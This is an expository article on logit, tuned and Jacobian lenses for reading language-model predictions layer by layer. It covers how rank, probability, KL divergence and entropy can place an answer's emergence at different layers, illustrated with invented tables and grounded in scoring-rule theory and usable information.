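# Rank, probability, KL divergence and entropy as measures of when a language model knows an answer

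## How a prediction is read from each layer of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The text passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer adjusts the numbers that a final step converts into a prediction. This conversion normally happens once, after the last layer. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in *interpreting GPT* to run it at every layer, and researchers have since used the idea to study how far into the network an answer first appears.

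If the right answer is present halfway through the model and gone by the end, a wrong reply does not prove ignorance. If the answer stops changing early, a system could skip the remaining layers and save computation. The prediction at a single layer is a list of fifty thousand or more probabilities, too many to plot against depth, so researchers reduce it to one number per layer. They usually use the rank of the answer, its probability, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the layer's prediction from the final one, or the entropy, which measures how spread out the prediction is. These measures often place the answer's first appearance at different layers, so a claim that a model "knew" something by layer 20 can depend on which measure the author chose.

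### From text to a probability for every token

A model reads text as *tokens*, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer then adds to that vector. Part of the addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and part comes from a small network that works on each position separately. Researchers call the running total at a position the *residual stream* because the layers add to the vector instead of overwriting it.

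Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $F_k$ for what layer $k$ adds. Unrolling the additions, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, gives for the last layer $L$:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})$$

The vector from any earlier layer is still one of the terms summed to give the final vector, though later layers may add something that cancels it.

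To get a prediction, the model first normalizes $h_L$. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) gives the formula for layer normalization, a common form of this step:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu(h)\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(h)} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The model then multiplies the result by its output matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token and so yields one raw score, or *logit*, per token. A function called softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

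$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Softmax keeps the order of the scores, but the probabilities depend on how far apart the scores are. Halving every score keeps the top token first but lowers its probability. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes a similar effect in GPT-2 models, where "confidence neurons" add large vectors in directions that have little direct effect on the scores through the output matrix. These vectors make the residual stream longer, so the final normalization scales everything down, which flattens the distribution without changing the tokens' ranks.

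### Three lenses

A *lens* is a rule for producing a distribution over tokens from $h_\ell$, and that distribution is the lens's *readout* at the layer. The logit lens applies the model's own closing steps unchanged:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe this as setting all the later additions $F_k$ to zero. At the last layer no additions remain, so the readout equals the model's real output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that forbid a word, reports checking this match for every prompt. Barez and colleagues leave the normalization out of the formula, as do Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) in *LLM Microscope*. If the code also leaves it out, the spread of the scores changes, and so do the probabilities and the entropy.

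The logit lens assumes that a concept at layer $\ell$ already lies along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states. Belrose and colleagues found that this assumption can fail badly. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readout averaged over a large body of text differed from the averaged final output by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one 75 times its size differed by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. An answer may therefore rank poorly at an early layer because the lens misreads that layer.

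The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$p_\ell^{\mathrm{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The constant $b_\ell$ approximates the additions from later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero even though their average may be far from zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues fit both by minimizing the KL divergence from the model's final output, averaged over ordinary text. They use that output as the target instead of correct answers so that training does not reward the lens for learning things the model has not.

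Using the tuned lens means assuming that a matrix and a constant are enough to translate between layers, and that a forecast of the final output is the right way to express what a layer contains. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) dispute the second assumption in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In roughly the first third of the network they studied, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt and so carries no information about the particular question. On a prompt with *Mars* as an intermediate step and *red* as the answer, the tuned lens ranked *red* first from 38 percent of the way through the network, with *Mars* pushed into lower ranks. A researcher who uses the tuned lens to locate when a model reaches an answer may instead be locating when the answer becomes predictable,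 which can happen before the model has worked it out.

Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to capture what a layer's state does to the output. Nudge the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the final vector shifts at that position and at later ones. For very small nudges the shift is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The matrix differs from one prompt and position to the next, so they average it over a thousand prompts and over all pairs of positions with $t' \geq t$:

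$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p_\ell^{J} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The J-lens assumes that the first-order effect approximates the whole effect well enough, and that one average matrix works for every context. Like the other two lenses, it can output only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, if at all.

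The J-lens's probabilities also mean something different, because it averages over later positions as well as the present one. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns that the resulting distribution shows content the model could put into words at some point, not a prediction of the next token. A large KL divergence from the final output therefore doesn't mean the readout is faulty. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, *orange* ranked first in the J-lens readout over a range of layers partway through the word "crookedly", although the next token was "edly".

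### Four statistics

Let $y$ be the token under study, $p_\ell$ a lens's readout at layer $\ell$, and $p_L$ the model's final output. The *rank* of $y$ is its place when all tokens stand in order of score:

$$r_\ell(y) = 1 + \#\{v : p_\ell(v) > p_\ell(y)\}$$

The rank of $y$ ranges from 1, the best, to the size of the vocabulary, which is about 50,000 for GPT-2 and over 250,000 for BLOOM. Rank shows how many tokens score higher than $y$, but not by how much.

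*Probability*, $p_\ell(y)$, is the share assigned to $y$, without regard to how the rest is divided among other tokens. Liu and colleagues use a probability of .01 as an example. After an opening such as "The", where almost anything may follow, the top-ranked token could have that probability. After "Harriet Tub", where the continuation is all but certain, a token with the same probability would rank much lower. *Log probability*, $\log p_\ell(y)$, keeps the layers in the same order but changes the size of the steps between them. Going from .01 to .02 adds one bit (with logarithms to base 2), and so does going from .30 to .60, although the second increase is thirty times as large in plain probability.

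*KL divergence* compares two whole distributions, and the order in which they enter matters. The usual direction puts the final output first:

$$D(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell) = \sum_v p_L(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p_L(v)}{p_\ell(v)}$$

The KL divergence weights each token by its final probability. Log loss is the negative log probability of the token that occurs, and the divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with $p_\ell$ when tokens follow $p_L$. It is zero only if the two distributions match.

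*Entropy* looks at one distribution by itself:

$$H(p_\ell) = -\sum_v p_\ell(v)\,\log_2 p_\ell(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, about 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000, when all tokens are equally likely. The formula does not include the answer $y$, so a layer's distribution that is concentrated on a wrong token has the same entropy as one equally concentrated on the right token.

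### Two targets, and three meanings of "knows"

Researchers measure rank and probability for a specific token, either the correct answer or the token that the model finally outputs. These are the same when the model answers correctly. When it answers incorrectly, a curve for the output token shows how the wrong answer's rank or probability changes from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues follow the output token because they want to predict whether a reply is correct, and a classifier in actual use doesn't have access to the correct answer.

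*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026), a study of questions with four answer options, compares each layer's ranking of the options with both the final layer's ranking and the correct answer. One analysis groups the options by their rank at the final layer and tracks each group's average rank through the earlier layers. This shows when the final order forms, whether or not that order is right. A separate analysis measures accuracy at each layer, as the fraction of questions on which the correct option ranks first.

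KL divergence from the final output involves no such choice, because it compares each layer with the model's own final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. *Lngram* (2026), which adds a memory component to a language model, reports lower KL than a baseline model at most middle and later layers and concludes that prediction-relevant information arrives earlier. The lower KL is evidence that the model's layers agree with its final output earlier, but a separate measurement is needed to show whether the model reaches correct answers earlier.

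In the weakest sense, a layer "knows" an answer if some reader, a lens or a trained classifier, can decode the answer from the layer's state. Readers differ, so any such claim should specify the reader. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) used the logit lens and a tuned reader to search for correct answers inside models whose final output was wrong. Of the failures where at least one reader found the answer, both found it in only 36 to 59 percent, depending on the model. The paper therefore treats readability as a property "under a named reader".

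In a stricter sense, the model knows the answer at a layer if the answer would rank first were computation to stop there. Lincroft and colleagues introduce the logit lens to beginners in these terms. This sense also depends on a lens, because the network produces no output at an intermediate layer such as layer 12. An answer that ranks first at one layer may not rank first at the end, because later layers may overwrite it.

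In the strongest sense, a layer's state contains an answer only if later layers use that information, which a readout can't establish without an intervention. In *activation patching*, a researcher copies a state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower had *France* as its top token at layer 20, with *Paris* third. Copying that state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the output from *Rome* to *Paris*. The state was enough to produce *Paris* in the new context even though *Paris* was not yet its top token.

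*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, classifiers could read the count accurately from the vectors for the objects, but patching those vectors no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped predictions even though the classifiers recovered little about the count. How well a classifier can read an answer from a layer therefore doesn't reliably show whether the model uses the answer there.

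### Five tokens, four layers

An invented example shows how much the statistics can differ on a single prompt. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the correct token is *Paris*. The upper rows give the readout at each layer, and the lower rows give the statistics calculated from it, using base-2 logarithms.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Final layer |
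|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Paris* | .10 | .21 | .01 | .60 |
| *London* | .05 | .20 | .96 | .30 |
| *the* | .50 | .20 | .01 | .04 |
| *a* | .20 | .20 | .01 | .03 |
| *of* | .15 | .19 | .01 | .03 |
| Rank of *Paris* | 4 | 1 | 2 (tied) | 1 |
| Log probability of *Paris* | −3.32 | −2.25 | −6.64 | −0.74 |
| KL from final output (bits) | 2.03 | 0.83 | 3.22 | 0 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.92 | 2.32 | 0.32 | 1.45 |

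*Paris* first ranks top at layer 2, but its probability passes one half only at the final layer. A researcher who takes low entropy as a sign that the model has settled on its answer will pick layer 3, where the model gives the wrong answer, *London*, a probability of 96 percent.

KL divergence seems to side with rank, since layer 2 comes closest to the final output before the end. The sum for that layer, token by token, is

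$$.60\log_2\tfrac{.60}{.21} + .30\log_2\tfrac{.30}{.20} + .04\log_2\tfrac{.04}{.20} + .03\log_2\tfrac{.03}{.20} + .03\log_2\tfrac{.03}{.19} \approx 0.83$$

But layer 2's prediction is almost uniform. *Paris* leads by one percentage point, and the entropy is within a thousandth of a bit of the maximum for five tokens. A uniform distribution, which contains no information about France, would have a KL of 0.87 bits from the same final output. Layer 2 has a lower KL than layer 3 mainly because it gives no token a very low probability, whereas layer 3 gives 1 percent to a token whose final probability is 60 percent. The result also depends on the cut-off. KL first falls below 1 bit at layer 2, but it falls below half a bit only at the last layer.

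Reversing the direction of the KL divergence gives 2.33, 1.08 and 1.50 bits for layers 1 to 3. Layer 3 is now closer to the final output than layer 1 is, whereas it was farther away in the original direction. The order changes because the reversed formula weights each token by the layer's own probabilities. Layer 3 assigns nearly all its probability to *London*, which has a probability of .30 in the final output, while layer 1 assigns half to *the*, which has a final probability of .04.

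At layer 3, the rank of *Paris* depends on how ties are handled. *Paris* has the same probability, .01, as three other tokens. The definition above ranks it second, but a program that breaks ties by position in the vocabulary could rank it anywhere from second to fifth. The one-half threshold is sensitive to the scale of the scores. If the scores at the final layer are halved, *Paris* still ranks first, but its probability falls to .41, and no layer passes the threshold.

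If the question instead asks for the capital of Britain and every probability stays the same, *London* is correct and the model's final choice, *Paris*, is wrong. The right answer ranks first at layer 3, with a probability of .96, and second at the end. The entropy and KL rows do not change, so layer 3 is still the worst of the three by KL divergence, even though it is the only layer that ranks the right answer first.

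## What scoring-rule theory says about the four statistics

Weather services have long needed to judge whole sets of probabilities by a single number, and statisticians developed the theory of scoring rules to do this. A *scoring rule* takes a forecast and the outcome that followed, and returns a number. The theory applies to language models if we treat each layer as a forecaster and its readout as its forecast. Bröcker (2008) remarks in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine produced the probabilities.

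Let $S(p,i)$ be the score of forecast $p$ when outcome $i$ occurs, with higher scores better. If the outcomes have true probabilities $q$, the forecast earns on average

$$S(p,q)=\sum_i q_i\,S(p,i)$$

A score is *proper* if no forecast $p$ earns more on average than the true probabilities $q$, so that $S(q,q)\ge S(p,q)$ for every $p$. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast earns less. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives these definitions and calls propriety essential for evaluating forecasts. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) says that under a proper rule "honesty is the best policy". Propriety also matters when scoring a model's layers, because under an improper score a readout with the wrong probabilities can beat one with the right ones on average.

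A question such as "What is the capital of France?" has only one right answer, so true probabilities here are frequencies over many questions. Suppose a layer gives the first of two options a probability of .6 and the second .4 on each of a thousand questions. If the first option is right on 600 of them, the readout is *calibrated*, meaning that each outcome's frequency matches its stated probability.

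### KL divergence as the regret of the log score

The *regret* of a forecast is the amount by which its average score falls short of what the true probabilities would earn. The log score is the log probability of the outcome, $S(p,i)=\log p_i$, and its regret is the KL divergence:

$$S(q,q)-S(p,q)=\sum_i q_i\log q_i-\sum_i q_i\log p_i=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}=D(q\,\|\,p)$$

Since KL divergence is positive unless $p=q$, the log score is strictly proper.

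The main alternative is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It compares the forecast with a vector that has a one for the outcome that occurred and zeros elsewhere:

$$S(p,i)=-\sum_j(\delta_{ij}-p_j)^2=2p_i-\sum_j p_j^2-1$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is one if $i=j$ and zero otherwise. The forecast's average score over $q$ is $2\sum_j q_jp_j-\sum_j p_j^2-1$, and the true probabilities' average score is $\sum_j q_j^2-1$. The true probabilities' score exceeds the forecast's by $\sum_j(q_j-p_j)^2$, the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities. If the true probabilities are .6 and .4 and a readout gives .8 and .2, its regret is 0.15 bits under the log score and .08 under the Brier score.

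Replacing $q$ with the final output $p_L$ gives the KL divergence that researchers plot against depth. It is the regret a layer would have if the model's final probabilities were the true ones. If they are not, a large divergence does not necessarily mean that the layer's prediction is worse. In the capital-of-Britain version of the five-token example, layer 3 diverges most from the final output but has the best log score on the right answer, *London* (−0.06, compared with −1.74 for the final output).

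Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to minimize this divergence, so it has the same standard built in. At best, it gives calibrated probabilities for the model's own output. These probabilities predict the correct answer well only to the extent that the model's output does.

### Average probability rewards false certainty

Averaging the answer's plain probability over prompts uses the score $S(p,i)=p_i$, known as the linear score, which is improper. If two options have true probabilities of .6 and .4, a readout that gives exactly those probabilities has an expected score of $.6\times.6+.4\times.4=.52$, while a readout that puts all its probability on the first option has an expected score of $.6\times1+.4\times0=.60$. The expected score $\sum_i q_ip_i$ is an average of the true probabilities $q_i$ weighted by the forecast $p_i$, so it is highest when the forecast puts all its weight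 on the most probable option. The average probability of the answer can therefore rise from one layer to the next because the later readout is more extreme, even if it contains no more information about the answer.

Taking logarithms before averaging removes the problem. No other function of the answer's probability does, apart from rescaled versions of the logarithm. José Bernardo published this result in 1979, and Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, state it for a finite set of more than two outcomes. Call a score *local* if it depends only on which outcome occurred and on the probability the forecast gave that outcome. A local score is proper only if it has the form

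$$S(p,i)=a\log p_i+b(i),\qquad a>0$$

The logarithm follows from a short argument. Suppose the score is a smooth function $f(p_i)$ and is proper. Then $p=q$ must maximize $\sum_i q_if(p_i)$ among all probabilities that add up to one. At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another gains nothing, so $q_if'(q_i)$ must have the same value for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, $q_1$ and $q_2$ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than one, so $t f'(t)$ must be constant, which makes $f$ a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. With two outcomes, the second probability is always one minus the first, so the condition is only $t f'(t)=(1-t)f'(1-t)$, which the Brier score also satisfies. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the smoothness assumption is unnecessary.

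A researcher who has stored only the answer's probability at each layer can compute essentially one proper score from it, the log score. If a question has only two answer options, the researcher can also compute the Brier score after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one.

Two layers can rank differently depending on whether we average their probabilities or their log probabilities. Suppose one layer gives the correct answer a probability of .9 on one prompt and .001 on another, while a second layer gives it .4 on both. The first layer has the higher mean probability, .45 against .40, but the lower mean log probability, −5.06 bits against −1.32. Those log means correspond to probabilities of .03 and .40. The first layer's log mean is lower because the .001 reduces it by much more than the .9 raises it.

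### Rank rewards the right order and nothing more

Top-1 accuracy is one if the correct answer ranks first and zero otherwise. Its expected value is the true probability of the outcome the forecast ranks first, so no forecast can have a higher expected score than the true probabilities. Any forecast with the same top outcome has the same expected score, which is why Gneiting and Raftery class top-1 accuracy as proper but not strictly proper.

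Reciprocal rank behaves in the same way but depends on the whole order. Its expected value is $\sum_i q_i/r_i$, where $q_i$ is the true probability of outcome $i$ and $r_i$ is its rank. The sum is largest when the most likely outcome has rank 1, the next most likely rank 2, and so on. With true probabilities of .6 and .4, every forecast that favors the first option has an expected reciprocal rank of $.6+.4/2=.80$, whether its probabilities are .51 and .49 or .99 and .01. The same reasoning applies to the mean rank, though specialists in search evaluation dispute whether averaging ranks makes sense.

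Propriety here depends on treating ties fairly. If tied tokens all take the best available place, a readout that gives every token the same probability ranks the answer first on every prompt and earns a perfect reciprocal rank, even though it contains no information. Gneiting and Raftery avoid this problem for accuracy by dividing the reward among the tied outcomes. Averaging $1/r$ over the tied places avoids it for reciprocal rank.

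Rank and probability constrain each other. If the answer has probability $p$ and rank $r$, at least $r$ tokens, including the answer, have a probability of $p$ or more, so $r$ cannot exceed $1/p$. An answer with a probability above one half must therefore rank first, while one with a probability of .001 can rank anywhere from first to about 1,000th. Rank constrains probability only weakly. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an answer at rank 1 could have a probability barely above .00002.

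### Entropy as the loss a forecast implies for itself

Entropy is the average log loss a forecast would have if its own probabilities were the true ones. The average log loss it really has, when outcomes follow $q$, is

$$-\sum_i q_i\log p_i=H(q)+D(q\,\|\,p)$$

If the readout is calibrated, then $p=q$, the KL divergence is zero, and entropy equals the average log loss. Without calibration, entropy can be far below that loss. In the five-token example, layer 3 has an entropy of 0.32 bits. If tokens follow the final output's distribution, layer 3's average log loss is the final output's entropy plus the KL divergence, $1.45+3.22=4.67$ bits.

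Agreement between entropy and log loss doesn't prove calibration. A uniform readout over five tokens has an entropy and a log loss of 2.32 bits whichever of the five is correct. Entropy measures how concentrated a forecast is, which Gneiting and Raftery call *sharpness*, and it depends only on the forecast. Calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, so establishing it requires checking the answers.

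The role of calibration is easiest to see when only the scale of the logits changes, which leaves each token's rank the same. The table shows how this change affects the final readout of the five-token example.

| | Logits halved | Unchanged | Logits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of *Paris* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of *Paris* | .41 | .60 | .79 |
| Log probability of *Paris* (bits) | −1.27 | −0.74 | −0.33 |
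| Entropy (bits) | 2.03 | 1.45 | 0.79 |
| KL from the unchanged readout (bits) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.31 |

All three readouts carry the same information, since anyone who knows the scale factor can convert one into another, but every statistic except rank differs between them. A cut-off of one half on the probability, or of one bit on the entropy, would put some of the readouts on one side and some on the other. This case can arise in practice because trained models change their confidence in the last layers.

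Rank is unaffected only by changes that preserve the order of the tokens' logits. Adding a different constant to each token's logit can change ranks as well as spoil calibration. The tuned lens's constant $b_\ell$ is meant to correct an error that includes such shifts.

### Calibration and resolution

A strictly proper score responds both to how much a readout reveals about the answer and to how well its probabilities match the frequencies. Bröcker proved that any such score splits into three parts. Let $\bar q$ be the overall frequencies of the answers, and let $q_p$ be their frequencies among the prompts on which the readout is $p$. For log loss, the split is

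$$\text{average loss}=\underbrace{H(\bar q)}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E\,D(q_p\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\,D(q_p\,\|\,p)}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

*Uncertainty* is the loss from always forecasting the overall frequencies. *Resolution* measures how much the answers' frequencies vary between readouts, and so how much the readout helps to distinguish the prompts. *Miscalibration* is the penalty for stating probabilities that differ from those frequencies. Allan Murphy derived this three-part split for the Brier score in 1973. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) uses the term "discrimination ability" for resolution, which may be clearer.

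An invented example illustrates the parts. Each question has two options, and each option is right half the time. Layer A always gives its favored option a probability of .90, and that option is right on 75 percent of the questions. Layer B always gives its favored option a probability of .65, and that option is right on 65 percent.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .75 | .65 |
| Average probability of the correct option | .70 | .545 |
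| Entropy (bits) | 0.469 | 0.934 |
| Uncertainty (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Resolution (bits) | 0.189 | 0.066 |
| Miscalibration (bits) | 0.133 | 0 |
| Average log loss (bits) | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Average Brier loss | .420 | .455 |

Layer A's readout carries almost three times as much information about the answer as layer B's, but it is so overconfident that its log loss is slightly higher. Someone who looked only at log probability would therefore conclude that layer B is closer to knowing the answers. Entropy makes layer A look far better than it is, because it implies a loss of 0.469 bits when the actual loss is twice that.

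The remedy is to recalibrate the forecasts and score them again. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) measures miscalibration as the difference between the average score of the original forecasts and that of their calibrated versions. Changing layer A's .90 to .75 lowers its log loss to 0.811 bits and puts it well ahead. For a real layer, the simplest correction is to multiply the logits by a single scale factor, fitted on separate prompts with known answers. This removes only the miscalibration that comes from the scale of the logits.

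The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, so it cancels when a researcher compares layers on the same prompts but not when the prompts differ. A layer may have a lower log loss on capital cities than on birth dates because capitals are easier to guess from overall frequencies. Gneiting and Raftery warn of this problem in weather forecasting, where some places and seasons are easier to predict than others. The usual fix is to divide a forecast's improvement over some reference by the greatest possible improvement, but they add that this generally produces an improper score even when the original was proper.

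In the bottom row of the table, layer A has the better Brier loss and layer B has the better log loss, although both scores are strictly proper. Strict propriety guarantees that the true probabilities get the best expected score, but it does not determine how other forecasts rank, because different scores penalize the same error differently. Bröcker concludes more generally that either of two uncalibrated forecasts may score better, even when one forecaster has all the information the other has, since poor calibration may outweigh better resolution.

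*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives a case where four scores don't all rank two forecasts the same way. The outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. Both forecasts have the right center, but one is too wide by some factor and the other is too narrow by the same factor. The wide forecast does better on the log score and on the quadratic score, the Brier score's counterpart for continuous quantities. The narrow forecast does better on a score based on cumulative probabilities, and the two tie on the spherical score, which depends on the angle between forecast and truth.

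### Log score or Brier score

The log and Brier scores differ most at low probabilities, which correct answers often have through much of a network's early layers. Suppose a correct answer's probability rises from .00001 to .001. Its log probability rises by 6.6 bits, while its own term in the Brier score, $(1-p)^2$, falls by .002. Plotted against depth, log probability would already be climbing steeply while the Brier score looked flat. A first-crossing layer would therefore depend heavily on which score the researcher used.

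Earthquake forecasters face the same choice, because the events they care about are rare. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compared the scores for an event with a true probability of .001, roughly the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck. A forecast of zero does better on average under the Brier score than any forecast above .002, but its expected loss under the log score is infinite, because the event can happen. Serafini and colleagues conclude that the choice of score should depend on the task. They suggest that the log score may suit a system that issues public alarms, because it penalizes overconfidence heavily and overconfidence in such a system can lead to deaths.

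Reinhard Selten regarded that harshness as a defect. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), he derived the quadratic score, of which Brier's is the standard form, from a list of requirements. One requirement is symmetry, which means that forecasting $p$ when the truth is $q$ should be penalized as much as forecasting $q$ when the truth is $p$. Squared distance meets this requirement, unlike KL divergence. Selten also objected that the log score has no lower limit and that tiny changes in a forecast can change it a lot.

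*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the size of the difference with an example in which the true distribution gives one label .901 and each of 99 others .001. A forecast that is certain of the first label has an expected log score of minus infinity, while the true probabilities score −0.78 (in natural logarithms). Under the paper's version of the Brier score, the expected scores are .802 and .812. The Brier score barely penalizes the forecast for ruling out 99 outcomes that together occur about one time in ten.

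Du defends the log score because nonlocal scores can rate a forecast higher even though it gave less probability to what happened. For example, one readout might give the correct token .40 and a single wrong token .60, while another gives the correct token .35 and each of 65 wrong tokens .01. The Brier loss is .72 for the first and .43 for the second, so the second scores better despite giving the correct token less probability. Du calls such results "unfortunate", but someone asking what the model would say if it stopped at that layer may well prefer the Brier score, because the correct token ranks second in the first readout and first, by a wide margin, in the second.

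For the same reason, the answer's probabilities alone don't determine whether the erratic layer (.9 and .001) or the steady layer (.4 each time) has the better Brier score. The score also depends on how each readout divides the remaining probability. If the erratic layer spreads it thinly and the steady layer puts it all on one wrong token, their average losses are .50 and .72, so the erratic layer does better. If the arrangement is reversed, the losses are 1.01 and .36, and the steady layer does better. The log score can be computed from the answer's probabilities alone, so they are enough to compare the layers.

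Statisticians disagree about whether a score should be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the true outcome. Bernardo argued that only the probability near the true value should count in judging a scientist's final conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this "subject to debate", since meteorologists often want to give credit for a near miss. Du grants that locality alone does not show which kind of score to prefer, and favors the log score partly because it is easier to interpret. An advantage of one bit in log score means that, on average, a forecast gave the outcome twice as much probability as its rival did, while a difference of .01 in Brier score has no similar interpretation. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* examines how scores rank forecasters once the outcomes are known, and finds that the quadratic and spherical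 scores do poorly compared with the log score.

The log score dominates language modeling partly because it is convenient. The Brier and spherical scores require a sum of squared probabilities over all possible texts, which is infeasible because the number of texts grows exponentially with length. Shao and colleagues got around this by scoring one token at a time. They trained translation and summarization models with Brier and spherical losses and reported substantial gains in text quality, which carried over to models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A readout also covers a single token, so the Brier score is just as easy to compute at every layer.

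Selten's objection applies especially to readouts, because the lens itself makes errors. If a lens misreads a layer and lowers the answer's probability from .0001 to .00000001, log probability drops by 13.3 bits, though no one would say that the layer contains the answer at either value. A few prompts with such errors can dominate a mean. The log score is still the better measure of how much probability the answer has gained, but a mean log probability is hard to trust without the spread of the values being averaged.

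### Usable information

The scores so far rate a particular readout. They don't measure how much more a different readout could find in the same layer's state. The residual-stream vectors of one layer, at all positions together, determine everything the later layers compute from them. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that computing on data cannot increase the information it carries about anything else. In this sense, a late layer never contains more information about the right answer than an early one, which would seem to imply that the model "knows" the answer as soon as it has read the question.

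That conclusion assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its example is intercepted enemy messages in code. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted text contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, since a sufficiently powerful computer could decrypt it, but it is worthless to a reader who cannot break the code.

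Their definition starts from a *predictive family* $\mathcal V$, the set of readers allowed. Let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that reader $f$ gives to $y$ after seeing $x$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for seeing nothing. The lowest average log loss that any reader in the family can achieve is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

and the *usable information* is the reduction in that loss from seeing $x$:

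$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

If the family contains every possible reader, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the data can increase it. Decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but raises its usable information from about zero to that of the plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features that researchers compute from text, which create no new information and only make the existing information more usable.

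Suppose the state of a network's early layer holds two independent random bits, and the answer is "yes" if they differ and "no" if they match. The state determines the answer, so it contains one bit of Shannon information about it. A linear reader, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability, can do no better than giving each answer a probability of .5 every time, because neither bit alone favors either answer. The state therefore has no usable information for that reader. If the next layer computes whether the bits differ and writes the result into the state, the usable information rises to one bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a state that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information and low usable information.

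A lens is a choice of reader. Training a tuned lens searches a family of readers for the one with the lowest expected log loss on the model's own output, so the result estimates usable information about that output. The logit lens is fixed, so its average log loss on correct answers is only an upper limit on $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ for any family that includes it, and the best reader in that family may do much better. Xu and colleagues also require the family to include readers that ignore their input, which keeps usable information from falling below zero. The logit lens always uses its input, so it can do worse than a forecast that ignores the layer and gives the overall frequencies of the answers.

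For a single prompt, the corresponding quantity is the answer's log probability with the layer's state minus its log probability without it. If a reader gives a common word a probability of .02 both with and without the state, the state has contributed nothing, however high the word ranks. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this quantity can be negative, when the reader would have done better to ignore the input.

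A larger family isn't always better. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and it grows with the complexity of the family. A powerful reader trained on a few hundred prompts may therefore fit the peculiarities of those prompts.

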